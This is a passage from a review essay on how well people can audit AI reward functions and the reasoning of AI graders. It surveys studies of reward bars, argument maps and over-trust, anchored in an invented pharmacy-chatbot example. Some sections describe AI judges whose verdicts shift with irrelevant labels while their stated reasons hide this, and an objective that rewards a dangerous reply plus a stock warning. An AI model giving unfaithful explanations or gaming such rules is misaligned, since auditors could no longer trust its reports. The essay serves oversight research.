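The 2024 study examined what people lose by seeing a summary of rewards instead of exact values. Participants had to find the path that collected the most value in a five-by-five grid, where each square was worth between −1 and +1. They saw a heat map that sorted the squares into one to eight groups without showing their exact values. In one grid the values fell steadily with distance from the best square, and in the other they were random. A second experiment replaced the squares with coloured samples whose value depended on how blue they were. After exclusions, each experiment had 45 participants.

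A program chose the groups with a method called the information bottleneck, which maximises

$$I(Y;Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

*X* is the original features, *Y* the reward and *Z* the groups. The first term is how much the groups reveal about the reward, and the second is how much detail they keep. *β* sets how heavily that detail is penalised. The researchers also made some deliberately poor groupings, such as vertical strips that had little to do with the squares' values, so that they could vary detail separately from distortion. Distortion is the error in predicting a square's value from its group.

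The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Asterisks mark the significant ones.

| Reward function | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and best path | Detail and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, steady values | −0.97* | −0.63* | 0.23 |
| Grid, random values | −0.83* | −0.68* | 0.53* |
| Colours, steady values | −0.47* | weak | 0.24 |
| Colours, values in steps | −0.40* | weak | 0.18 |

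In both experiments, more detail went with significantly more effort when the researchers pooled the results within each experiment and allowed for differences between individuals. Distortion consistently hurt people's ranking of the features, but its effect on finding the best path was clear only in the grid. One likely reason is that some people found the best path through the colours by luck. Another is that the grid's heat map lay on the squares, while in the colour task people had to read a separate chart and carry the information over. Larkin and Simon's theory predicts that kind of difficulty, and it suggests printing the points on the sample reply that earns them rather than in a separate key.

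A summary can look simple and still group things poorly. People learned less from a map with a few vertical strips than from one with a few useful regions, though the two look equally simple. A developer that publishes only an abstraction of its objective has also decided for the auditors which differences matter. Sanneman and colleagues ask who would control explanations tailored to different users.

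### Reward bars, alone and in combination

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University. They excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course, but half the participants studied engineering and 78% had played similar games for at least ten hours. In the study's simple war game, a tank had to attack one of four areas each turn. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost them for damage to itself or its allies.

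Participants predicted each of 14 decisions and then saw what the tank did. A control group saw only the action and the score. The other groups also saw reward bars, saliency maps, or both. A saliency map uses bright colours to mark the parts of the scene that most affected the agent's predictions.

At the end, everyone described how the agent made decisions. Only the group with both displays scored significantly higher than the control group (*p* = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen bars scored higher than people who hadn't (*p* = 0.012), while the evidence that maps helped was weaker (*p* = 0.086). The bars therefore probably account for much of the improvement, even though bars alone did not significantly improve scores over the control.

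No display consistently helped people predict what the agent would do, and nobody seemed to improve with practice. When the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both displays did worst and the control group did best. People with both displays also accounted for 17 of the 27 timeouts. They could describe the agent better in general, but they couldn't reliably predict its next action, which is closer to what an auditor has to do.

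The bars did reveal that the agent kept predicting penalties for hitting its allies, even when it was attacking an enemy and had no reason to expect them. It had sometimes acted at random during training, and its predictions still reflected those accidents. Only eight people mentioned this, all from the group that saw reward bars. That is roughly one in eight of that group, but nobody had asked them to look for faults. Reading the reward function's rules would not have exposed this fault, because it was in what the agent had learned.

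In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) combined bars with a different aid, a video. Their agents drove on a simulated motorway and earned points for speed, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. The video showed what happened after the agent's choice alongside what would have happened if it had taken its second-best option. Participants, most of whom rated their knowledge of AI as low, had to say which of two rewards an agent prioritised.

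| Display | Correct, first study (115 people) | Correct, second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Bars and videos of both outcomes | 64% | 63% |
| Bars only | 45% | 48% |
| Videos of both outcomes only | 42% | 40% |
| Summary of the agent's behaviour | 31% | not tested |

Combining the bars with the videos helped most with an agent whose main rewards were for changing lanes and for being in the right-hand lane. These are hard to tell apart because moving to the right-hand lane also means changing lanes. The bars show why the agent chose an action, and the videos show what difference the choice made. Neither was nearly as useful alone, and people given both were still wrong more than a third of the time.

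Participants also disliked the combination. In the second study, where everyone tried all three displays, 53% ranked it last and 57% ranked the videos first. Participants' confidence did not differ significantly between displays, so they had little sense of which one was helping them. A developer that chose a display based on public preference would have picked the videos over the combination, even though the combination worked best.

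Showing more doesn't always help, though. Septon and colleagues tested 127 people on driving agents and 159 on Pac-Man. Some people saw bars beside still images of an agent, taken at either its most decisive moments or typical ones. Others watched short clips of either kind of moment, without bars. Bars improved people's judgements of the agents' priorities in both games. Choosing decisive moments helped only in Pac-Man, and adding them to bars brought no significant overall gain. Adding them may have helped when an agent's rewards were close in value. For an agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people who saw bars at decisive moments got 55% right, compared with 44% for people who saw bars at typical moments, but the margins of error overlap.

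The still images that Septon and colleagues put beside the bars showed the agent's situation but not what followed, whereas Amitai and colleagues showed the result of the agent's choice and of the alternative. That comparison may have made the bars more useful, although no experiment has isolated its effect.

Decision trees can also help people predict behaviour. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) reports an experiment with 231 people in which trees helped participants predict a self-driving car's actions better than text did, although participants rated text as more usable. Those trees set out the car's actual policy, so following a branch led to an action. The pharmacy's tree leads to a sum, and Siu and colleagues' trees of formal rules, which didn't help, led to neither an action nor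 a sum.

### Highlighting some rules and not others

A developer with a long objective may highlight the rules it considers most important or least certain. A robot experiment suggests that highlighting some rules can change how people treat the others. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a mug across a table. Everyone knew the four objectives: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, stay away from the laptop, and stay away from people.

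Participants gave demonstrations under three conditions: the robot asked for a demonstration without guidance, first showed how it would do the task, or named an objective it was uncertain about. When it named an objective, participants varied more in how they handled the other objectives. In the task where the robot flagged distance from people, distance from the laptop varied 3.4 times as much between participants as it did without guidance. The tilt of the mug varied 1.9 times as much, and height above the table 1.5 times. The other task, in which the robot flagged the laptop, showed a similar but mostly weaker pattern.

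Merker and colleagues think people paid less attention to the objectives that the robot hadn't flagged. Participants overwhelmingly reported concentrating on the one it had flagged, although the instructions had told them to do so. The flagged objective became more variable too, by a factor of 4.5 in the task about people. Apparently, some participants took a request about distance to mean a safe working distance, and others as far away as possible. With only 12 participants, the results are a reason for concern about highlighting, not a measurement of its effect.

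Leaving people to find the problem themselves also worked badly. After watching the robot do the task, they often misidentified the objective it had failed to learn. An auditor who only watches a chatbot may have the same trouble.

Highlighting could mislead someone auditing the pharmacy's objective. Suppose the published diagram puts a red border round R3 and R5, the two rules about safety. An auditor checks R3, sees that the dangerous reply includes a warning, and moves on. But the reply earns all 4 of its points from R1, R2 and R4, which look harmless and have no border. An auditor who follows the highlighting closely is therefore less likely to notice that the objective rewards the dangerous reply.

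Highlighting could still help people get through a long document. A sensible precaution would be to let auditors read an unmarked version first, or to assign panel members different rules to concentrate on. Merker and colleagues tested neither idea. Their participants were also teaching a robot rather than looking for faults. An auditor who knows that the developer chose the highlights might search the unmarked rules more carefully.

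### From games to chatbots

All these experiments used small games, simulated cars and robots, not language models. The driving agents had five actions and the tank had four. A chatbot can write a practically unlimited number of replies, so no chart can show a bar for each one. The chatbot may also learn to get high scores from the grader in ways that no rule mentions. Sanneman and colleagues leave simplified explanations of language models' rewards to future work.

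Chatbot objectives are easier to audit in some ways. When each reply gets its own score, the auditor doesn't have to forecast rewards many steps ahead, as people had to with the tank. Rule-based objectives also have named parts, whereas a reward model trained on preference labels may give only a single number.

In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Calvante Siebert propose explaining reward functions without named parts by showing pairs of behaviours with the reward for each. If a car earns 4 points for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a reader can guess that the function penalises swerving. A program looks for pairs of short, realistic behaviours that are similar but differ in reward. The researchers tested the pairs on a neural network that stood in for a human reader, and it became better at predicting rewards, though not perfect.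 We don't yet know whether people would learn as much, but the format closely resembles the pharmacy's table of replies.

Such a table also lets outsiders check a proposed repair. This is useful because people who have asked for a change tend to assume that it worked (*Assessing Policy Updates*, 2025). The obvious repair to the pharmacy's objective is to raise the penalty in R3 from 3 points to 10. This lowers the total for the dangerous reply without a warning from 1 to −6, but the same reply with a stock warning still earns 4. Someone who read only the revised rules might well approve the repair, since the safety rule is now much stricter.

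A new rule that takes off 5 points for any dose above the leaflet's limit would work better. The dangerous reply with a warning would fall to −1, below the cautious reply, and the correct dose would stay at 4. The rule would still not penalise a dose that is within the limit but unsafe with the customer's other medicines. It would also depend on the AI grader detecting that the dose was too high.

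## Checking how the rules were applied in a single case

Good rules still produce a bad score if the AI grader misapplies them. Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's chatbot how many tablets of a prescription medicine to take each day. The chatbot replies that the official leaflet says two, and adds that the pharmacist can order more when they run out. The customer rates the reply helpful. The grader then explains its score:

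1. The reply gives a number of tablets, so it answers the question (R1: +2).
2. It cites the official leaflet (R2: +1).
3. It gives a prescription dose but mentions the pharmacist, so there is no penalty (R3: 0).
4. The customer rated the reply helpful (R4: +1).
5. The total is 4.

The error is in step 3. R3 deducts 3 points unless the reply includes advice to ask a pharmacist. This reply mentions the pharmacist only as someone who can order more tablets, so the correct total is 1. An auditor who accepts the 4 because the explanation sounds reasonable shows over-trust, which means following an AI's answer or reasoning when it is wrong.

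Nobody appears to have tested whether a diagram of a grader's reasoning helps people catch such faults. In the closest experiments, people either checked an AI's verdicts against written guidelines, without diagrams, or checked diagrams of an AI's reasoning about puzzles.

### Written reasons and over-trust

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 apply written guidelines on how tutors should praise students. Under the guidelines, praise should be specific and credit effort, so a bare "good job" fails. The 95 participants, about half of them trained tutors, studied the guidelines and then judged whether tutors' messages met them. In one round they worked alone, and in the others they saw GPT-4's verdict, either by itself, with written reasons, with the relevant words highlighted, or with both reasons and highlights. The researchers arranged for GPT-4 to be wrong about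 four of the 20 messages in each round.

Written reasons significantly increased over-trust in GPT-4, while highlighting did not. When GPT-4 was wrong, tutors who saw only its verdict misjudged 66% of messages, and tutors who also saw its reasons misjudged 75%. For the other participants, the figures were 76% and 80%. These messages were hard even without GPT-4's help, since people working alone misjudged just over half of them.

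The reasons made people agree with GPT-4 more often whether its verdicts were right or wrong, so they had no significant effect on overall accuracy. That does little harm if the aim is to get most messages right, but an auditor's job is to catch the wrong verdicts. Reasons and highlighting also slowed people down, from six or seven seconds per message to between ten and thirteen.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found a way to help people without this drawback. The Google DeepMind researchers asked people to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence level. People who saw the reasoning, verdict and confidence level trusted the assistant too much. Those who saw only the search results and quotations did better when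 the assistant was right and no worse when it was wrong.

That result comes from the 280 of 1,918 sentences that the assistant was least sure about. On these, the majority vote of people working alone was right 71% of the time, while the assistant was right 61% of the time. The benefit also disappeared as people gained practice.

Someone checking the pharmacy's grader might therefore do best to read R3 and the chatbot's reply side by side, without the grader's argument. A graph of the grader's reasoning still presents that argument, so it has to make faults in the reasoning easier to see without making the argument more persuasive.

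### Checking a solution step by step

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a graph helps people find a faulty step. They gave 125 undergraduates AI-written solutions to school mathematics problems. One problem was to find the area, in square feet, of a bathroom 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 six-inch tiles long. The answer is 50. A solution might contain a calculation error, a wrong unit conversion or an invented fact.

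Each student checked ten solutions in one of four formats. Plain text gave the steps in paragraphs. Interactive text showed one step at a time, and pseudo-code listed the steps as lines of a simple program. The interactive graph showed quantities as boxes and the operations connecting them as arrows. Students decided whether each solution was correct and, if not, named the step where it went wrong.

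| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 65 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 60 seconds |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 58 seconds |

Participants did significantly better at both tasks with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text. No two formats differed significantly in speed. The paper prints the same test statistic for the overall differences in verdicts, faulty steps and time. This is almost certainly a mistake, but the paper reports separate figures for the comparisons between pairs of formats.

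The graph came first in every column, but the gain over plain text can't be credited to the graph itself, because the three interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another. Unlike plain text, all three kept the problem on screen beside the solution, included a short summary of the known quantities, and gave each quantity its own colour throughout. Larkin and Simon's theory predicts that these features would help, since they save the reader from searching. The graph may have a real advantage of about five points over interactive text, but an experiment with only about 30 students per format could easily fail to detect it.

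The verdicts are also hard to interpret because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, more than the average for any format. The researchers chose this ratio to cover nine kinds of error without tiring the students, but it means a format could have raised accuracy just by making them more suspicious. Each student saw only one correct solution, so there were only about 30 chances per format to observe a false alarm.

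The results for faulty steps are more convincing. Each solution had four to seven steps, so a student who suspected an error still had to work out which step was wrong. The rise from 66% to 85% is large and suggests that the interactive displays helped people follow the reasoning.

These students had all taken a mathematics course beyond high school, so school mathematics was easy for them and they could work out the answer themselves. An auditor can check the pharmacy grader's addition in the same way. But in step 3, the auditor has to decide what counts as telling someone to ask a pharmacist.

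### The same argument as text and as a map

Zhou and colleagues compared a well-designed graph with bare paragraphs. *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison. For each puzzle, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced an argument map, and the researchers used it to make a graph and a text with the same content. The text had headings and bullet points, like a typical chatbot answer.

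The 204 participants were American adults recruited online, and about a quarter had a graduate degree. Some solved verbal puzzles, such as using a list of someone's activities that day to work out when they could have gone to the park. Others solved picture puzzles, where they had to choose the shape that completed a pattern. Everyone answered 15 puzzles. After each answer, they saw the AI's reasoning and could change their answer. The AI's reasoning led to a wrong answer in five of the puzzles.

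Wang and colleagues measured over-trust as the share of those five on which people ended up with the AI's wrong answer. They also measured error correction, the share on which people rejected the AI's answer and chose the right one. The table shows how the map changed results compared with the text:

| Measure | Verbal puzzles | Picture puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer (over-trust) | 14 points lower | no significant difference |
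| Rejected a wrong answer and chose the right one (error correction) | 13 points higher | 23 points lower |
| Rejected the AI's correct answer | no significant difference | 19 points higher |
| Satisfaction, on a seven-point scale | 0.8 lower | 0.7 higher |

The map therefore helped people catch the AI's mistakes in verbal puzzles but made them worse at picture puzzles. This is the best evidence so far that a graph of AI reasoning can reduce over-trust, because the text contained the same argument. But the lines and boxes may not account for all of the benefit, since the map also shortened each claim to a few words, with the full sentence available on demand, and let people open and close branches.

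The gain on verbal puzzles came mostly from the hard ones, where over-trust fell by 20 points and error correction rose by 18. Wang and colleagues conclude that a map helps only when the reasoning is demanding enough. That is plausible, but each participant saw just one easy puzzle with faulty reasoning, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit on easy puzzles. Across all the hard verbal puzzles, including those where the AI was right, the map improved people's decisions by only 6 points, which was not statistically significant.

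### Why the effect reversed

Wang and colleagues explain the reversal much as Larkin and Simon would. A diagram helps when its structure matches the problem's. In a verbal puzzle, each line of the map stands for a step in the logic, so a reader can check each step. In a picture puzzle, the map turned shapes and shades into statements, so readers had to keep the pattern in mind while they worked out which part of it each statement described. Many asked for highlighting on the pictures themselves, as did 27% of those who read the text version. Puzzle difficulty can't explain the reversal, since the map did harm on both easy and hard picture puzzles.

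People also spent less time on picture puzzles with the map than with the text (28 seconds compared with 37). Wang and colleagues suggest that the map made people feel they understood the reasoning, and that this feeling replaced checking and made faulty reasoning more credible. Their figures only weakly support this. If faulty reasoning had seemed more credible, people should have accepted more of the AI's wrong answers, but over-trust did not rise significantly. They more often rejected a correct answer, or replaced a wrong one with another wrong one, which looks more like confusion.

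The kinds of mistake the AI made may also have contributed. The researchers produced faulty reasoning by having GPT-5.4 argue for a randomly chosen wrong answer. In the verbal puzzles, the AI typically drew a wrong conclusion from sound evidence. In the picture puzzles, it was more likely to get the evidence itself wrong, for instance by misdescribing a shape. An argument map displays the link between evidence and conclusion, so it should help more with spotting a bad link than with spotting a false statement. The experiment was not designed to distinguish this explanation from the researchers' own.

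The pharmacy grader's reasoning shows the difference:

```
TOTAL: 4
|
+-- R1: +2  <--  the reply gives a number of tablets
+-- R2: +1  <--  the reply cites the leaflet
+-- R3:  0  <--  the reply mentions the pharmacist
+-- R4: +1  <--  the customer rated it helpful
```

The statement on the third line is true, but it does not justify a zero. The map puts the statement next to the zero, which gives an auditor who knows R3 a fair chance of seeing the problem. If the grader had instead written "the reply tells the customer to ask a pharmacist", the line would look correct, and the auditor could find the fault only by reading the reply.

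### People who enjoy hard thinking

Wang and colleagues also measured how much participants enjoy effortful thinking, by asking whether they agreed with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems." On verbal puzzles, the map cut over-trust by about 20 points among people who scored high on this scale, but made no reliable difference among those who scored low. The researchers' explanation is that readers still have to inspect the argument a map lays out.

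This matters for public audits because a parent who wants a quick answer about a chatbot may get nothing from the map. But the analysis was exploratory. Across both kinds of puzzle, the more people enjoyed effortful thinking, the more the map also tended to make them reject the AI's *correct* answers. Part of the reason may be that the map made them more suspicious in general, which would produce more false alarms in an audit.

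### Where the experiments agree

Zhou and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found that a graph can help people catch faults in verbal, step-by-step reasoning that has one right answer. Their results differ on how much text can help. In the mathematics experiment, interactive text improved people's ability to find faulty steps, compared with plain text, by about two-thirds as much as the graph did, whereas Wang and colleagues' map did better than text that was already well organised. Both results would make sense if people benefit from seeing reasoning in small pieces that they can check against the original problem. Interactive text and graphs both allowed this in the mathematics experiment, but the map of a picture puzzle did not because its pieces were hard to match to the picture.

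Two smaller studies suggest that extra structure is no help in itself. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested six ways of writing out an AI's reasoning. All of them were text, and the 50 participants came from university classes. These are the results for three of the formats:

| Format | False alarm rate | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|
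| Plain steps | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 20.8% | 90.5% |

Plain steps did best on both measures, but the differences in false alarms are small in absolute terms. Each person judged one solution in each format, so 7.7% and 20.8% probably mean 2 false alarms out of 26 and 5 out of 24. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% is harder to dismiss, but the formats also differed in wording and detail, which could have made some faults easier to find.

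Plain steps worked far better here than in the mathematics experiment, where students who read plain text found 66% of the faulty steps. One likely reason is that Lim and colleagues showed each person the same problem in all six formats, so a faulty solution stood out from the others. An auditor could do something similar by asking several graders to score the same reply and looking at where their reasons differ.

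*ReTrace* (2025) deals with the much longer reasoning that current models produce before they answer. Its designers first tried a diagram of boxes and arrows with four experts. Most of the experts preferred other layouts, and the designers dropped the diagram after concluding that crossing lines offered no advantage in dense reasoning. They then compared raw text with a timeline and with a set of nested blocks that opened to show more detail.

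The 18 participants found the blocks significantly less work than raw text, and they tended to summarise the model's strategy better with either the blocks or the timeline. But they were no better at judging whether its answer was correct. Seventeen of the 18 judged correctly with raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were easy and left almost no room for improvement, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit on harder ones.

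In both displays, a second AI model had sorted the reasoning into phases and written the summaries. Readers who looked only at the summaries therefore relied on that model too. An auditor who read an AI-drawn graph of a grader's reasoning would likewise rely on the model that drew it. A summary of step 3 could easily change "mentions the pharmacist" to "refers to a pharmacist".

### What people like and what helps them

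In Wang and colleagues' experiment, people gave higher ratings to the format they did worse with. On verbal puzzles, people who had the map did better than those who had text, but they were less satisfied and found their format harder to use. On picture puzzles, people who had the map did much worse, but they found it more engaging and more helpful. Each person saw only one format, so nobody compared the two directly.

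The ratings for verbal puzzles make some sense, because the map made the AI's mistakes easy to see and people who noticed them lost confidence in the AI. After finding one error, a participant wrote, "I didn't trust the AI to give me a correct answer". Noticing errors and losing trust is useful for an auditor, even though it is unpleasant for someone who wants help with a puzzle.

Preference and performance don't always conflict. In the mathematics experiment, students who had the graph were the most satisfied and the most accurate. Lim and colleagues report a sharp divergence, but their evidence is mixed. The plan format won the most votes overall, with 26% against 22% for plain steps, a difference of two people. Participants most often named the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors. That choice was defensible, because the format came second for finding the faulty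 step, although it had the highest false alarm rate.

### Reasons that the grader leaves out

All these formats present the reasons an AI gives, which may differ from what determined its verdict. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six models to choose the better of two answers and explain the choice. They attached false labels to the answers, such as a date of 1950 for the first and 2025 for the second, and then swapped the labels. The answers stayed the same, so a fair judge would have made the same choice both times.

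On factual questions, swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points toward whichever answer had the newer date, but its explanations never mentioned the dates. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned the dates either. Two other models often mentioned the dates when they judged factual questions, but their choices still shifted by more than 30 points.

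These are old models, and current graders may be harder to sway. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, 2026) also found that irrelevant labels changed both the rankings and the explanations that AI judges gave for the same texts. A procedure called Proof-Before-Preference markedly reduced the problem.

A graph of such an explanation could be accurate and still mislead. It might have a box for "clearer and more detailed" and a line from it to the verdict, but no box for the date. An auditor could check every line, find nothing wrong and approve a verdict that depended on the label.

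The arrows between steps can mislead as well. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) describes a test in which people read an AI's reasoning and tried to pick the earlier step that had influenced a later one. A step was the correct answer if removing it changed what the AI wrote. As the title indicates, people can get these connections wrong. Anyone who turns reasoning text into a graph has to guess at the same connections, so an arrow may show what would be logical rather than what the AI did.

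A grader can also state the right reasons and give the wrong score. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares AI graders with experts who marked students' mathematics. In two of its examples, the AI named the student's key error and still gave too many marks. The AI graders were generally lenient when the student's approach looked plausible or ended with the right answer, while the experts insisted on every step the rubric required. The pharmacy's grader would make this mistake if it wrote that the reply never tells the customer to ask a pharmacist but deducted no points. With fixed points, an auditor can catch this by comparing each reason with its score, but that would be harder if the rule let the grader award anything from 0 to 10.

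An auditor who can run the grader can test it without relying on its explanations. The auditor could resubmit the pharmacy's reply with a false date attached, which should leave the score at 1. Then they could replace the sentence about ordering more tablets with "ask your pharmacist before you take this", which should raise the score to 4. If the grader gives both versions 4 points, it isn't applying R3 correctly, however convincing its reasons look as text or as a graph.

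## What training and expertise add

Most people in the experiments so far had little practice with the diagrams they read, which somebody else had usually drawn. The strongest results for argument maps come from university students who spent a term learning to draw their own, then took tests on ordinary written arguments without any maps. These results show what people can learn by making maps, but not whether an untrained reader would benefit from a map that a developer had published.

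### A term of drawing arguments

*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) is a study of a 12-week seminar for first-year students at Princeton University. A total of 105 students took it between 2013 and 2017, in classes of fifteen. In class, they worked in twos and threes, using software to map arguments from professional philosophy, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion. The instructors rarely explained a text, leaving students to work out its structure. Students also spent about five and a half hours a week mapping new texts as homework. They got comments on a draft, revised it, and then got written comments on the finished map.

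The students answered logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), the entrance exam for American law schools, at the start and end of term. Seminar students got 2.6 more questions right at the end, while a comparison group of 56 first-years who had not taken the seminar got 0.5 more right. The effect size was 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.04.

Some of that gap may come from the students' different starting scores. The seminar group began 1.5 questions behind, and people with low scores tended to improve more. After adjusting for starting scores, Cullen and colleagues estimated the seminar's advantage at 1.5 questions instead of 2.1, still a clear gain.

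They also compared essays, which are closer to what an auditor has to write. Fifteen seminar students and 44 students from a philosophy lecture course wrote about the same readings. A grader who knew neither the writers nor the purpose of the study gave the seminar students higher marks (*d* = 0.87), although with so few essays the true effect could be from 0.26 to 1.48. On a nine-point scale for understanding the arguments, the seminar students averaged 7.5 and the lecture students 5.8. Dwyer and colleagues found no such gain in understanding when students studied a finished map for ten minutes.

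The seminar may have succeeded for reasons other than its use of maps. Cullen and colleagues could not assign students at random, although they recruited the comparison group mainly from students who had wanted a place in the seminar and not got one. All the students were at Princeton, a highly selective university. Most importantly, the comparison group took ordinary courses and had no intensive training in analysing arguments without diagrams. A seminar with the same small classes, close reading and weekly comments might have worked just as well with written outlines instead of maps.

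In 2018, the researchers said they were running laboratory experiments to settle this. Beginners would learn argument analysis from examples in either prose or diagrams, then answer questions about the structure of short texts, each shown beside a diagram or a matching verbal description. That design would also have shown whether a short lesson is enough to make a finished map useful. The researchers do not appear to have published the results. Cullen and Sharma's border-wall pilot does not answer the question either, because its participants had no training and its reported results concern their opinions.

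### How much of the gain comes from the maps

In 2004, philosophy instructors at Carnegie Mellon University made the comparison that the Princeton study lacked, between students taught to analyse arguments with diagrams and students taught without them. Over two terms, 269 students learned argument analysis in an introductory course. In some classes, 103 students learned with diagrams, starting with two lectures and continuing with weekly homework. The other 166 learned from lists of premises and by paraphrasing what they had read. At the start and end of term, all the students read short arguments, identified the conclusion and the reasons, worked out how the reasons fitted together, and judged whether each argument was good.

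Students who had learned diagrams improved by 22 percentage points in each term, and the others improved by 18. The four-point difference was small but statistically significant in both terms after allowing for starting scores. If the comparison is fair, diagrams account for less than a fifth of the diagram students' gain, and the rest came with either method.

The comparison isn't entirely fair. Students chose their own classes, and the instructors differed. The markers didn't see names, but they could have worked out which kind of class a student came from if there was a diagram on the page. In the first term, all the diagram students took the last test as part of their final exam, while only a third of the others did, so the diagram students may have tried harder. But in the second term, when everyone took it on the last day of classes, the gap between the groups was the same. The students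 drew their diagrams by hand, so any benefit did not depend on software.

Van Gelder, Bissett and Cumming (2004) report much larger figures in *Cultivating Expertise in Informal Reasoning*, from a 12-week course at the University of Melbourne. They based the course on the theory of deliberate practice, which holds that people become experts through exercises that target particular skills, get steadily harder and come with expert feedback. Students did nearly all the exercises in mapping software that recorded every click. Their reasoning improved substantially, and those who practised more tended to improve more. This fits the theory, but keen students may have both practised more and tried harder in the final test.

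The founder's enthusiasm could also have inflated the results, so Twardy, a sceptical and inexperienced teacher from another university, took over the lectures. Twardy's *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* reports that the class of about 135 students still gained 0.72 standard deviations, compared with about 0.8 under the founder. But the founder still taught two of the nine discussion groups. The two papers also seem to cover some of the same students, so they may not be independent evidence.

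Van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, pooled 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-term course based on argument maps. Students gained about 0.7 standard deviations on average, and about 0.85 in the 15 studies with the most intensive practice. Other researchers had estimated gains of 0.11 for an ordinary term at university and 0.34 for critical-thinking courses in general. These comparisons involve different students, teachers and tests, and many of the 26 studies were unpublished. Van Gelder, who had helped to develop the method, wrote that nobody had run a large randomised trial of it.

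A before-and-after gain can be misleading without a control group. In *Rational Thinking and Argument Evaluation in Higher Education Students*, a conference paper from April 2026, 149 students took a brief computer course in either rational thinking or a reading strategy. Both groups were significantly better at evaluating arguments a week later, and neither improved more than the other. The researchers suggest that students learned from taking the test. That could also explain part of the gains in Melbourne. It probably doesn't explain why those gains were larger than the gains from other courses, because students in those courses also took a test twice.

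The choice of test matters even more. Most of the earlier studies used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, which has 34 multiple-choice questions. Cullen and colleagues report that when students in other studies took both this test and LSAT questions, the effects were a third as large on the LSAT questions. They consider the LSAT the better measure, partly because the two versions of the California test share some questions. If the same ratio held for van Gelder's average of 0.7, the gain on LSAT questions would be a little over 0.2. The Princeton seminar produced a much larger gain, perhaps because its students worked on real texts and got so much individual feedback.

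Later research hasn't resolved these doubts. *Charting the field* (2025) reviews 45 studies of argument maps in higher education. Thirty-four were quasi-experiments, which typically compare groups without assigning people to them at random, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. Only 11 reported teaching students how arguments work, and another 18 only introduced them to the software. The reviewers call for large randomised trials. They did not grade the quality of the studies, and they discuss the Princeton seminar under the same heading as Dwyer and colleagues' experiments with finished maps. The number of favourable studies is therefore weak evidence that a finished map helps the person reading it.

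### What people learn by drawing

In the Melbourne course Twardy describes, students learned to check their argument maps with the Rabbit Rule, which requires every meaningful term in the conclusion to appear somewhere in each reason given for it. The name comes from the saying that you can't conclude something about rabbits if you haven't been talking about rabbits.

The pharmacy's argument for R2 breaks this rule. Its conclusion is that replies that cite the leaflet are safer, and its only stated reason is that leaflets are accurate. "Replies", "cite" and "safer" don't appear in the reason. To repair the map, somebody has to add the missing premises:

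- Replies that cite an accurate source are accurate.
- Accurate replies are safer.

The first premise is false whenever the chatbot misquotes the leaflet. Someone drawing the map has to write this premise down, though they could easily assume it without noticing when reading the original argument.

Twardy thought a 12-year-old could check a map against the Rabbit Rule by circling matching words. But bright university students kept breaking the rule for about half the term because they filled in the missing premises in their heads. They found such gaps much easier to see in other people's maps, which is encouraging for an auditor, who could learn in a few minutes to circle the words in a developer's map. However, the rule checks only words, not their meanings, so it would pass the argument that a crust of bread is better than nothing, nothing is better than a juicy steak, and so a crust of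 bread is better than a juicy steak.

Other conventions took longer to learn. The most common mistake was to draw two premises that depend on each other as if they were separate reasons. In the pharmacy's map, the accuracy of the leaflets supports R2 only if replies quote them correctly. Drawing these as separate reasons implies that R2 would still have support if one of them failed. A reader who doesn't know the convention could miss this error or misread a correct map.

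Students also confused evidence with explanation. A third-year class that had skipped the usual three-week introduction mapped a chapter about people who act against their stated beliefs. In one example, an American researcher travelled with two Chinese friends in 1930. Almost every hotel and restaurant they visited served them, but most of those that later answered a survey said they would refuse Chinese customers. In the chapter, this result was evidence for a theory of inconsistency. Most students drew the arrow backwards, with the theory as a reason to believe the result. After Twardy pointed this out, most of them got it right within another map or two.

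An auditor could make the same mistake with the pharmacy chain's R3. If the chain says it introduced the rule after a customer took the wrong dose, that explains why the rule exists but isn't evidence that the rule prevents wrong doses.

Twardy noted that most of these students had never seen an argument map, so they had to learn to read maps as well as draw them. A developer that publishes a map for the general public relies on a skill most readers have never practised.

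### Knowing the subject

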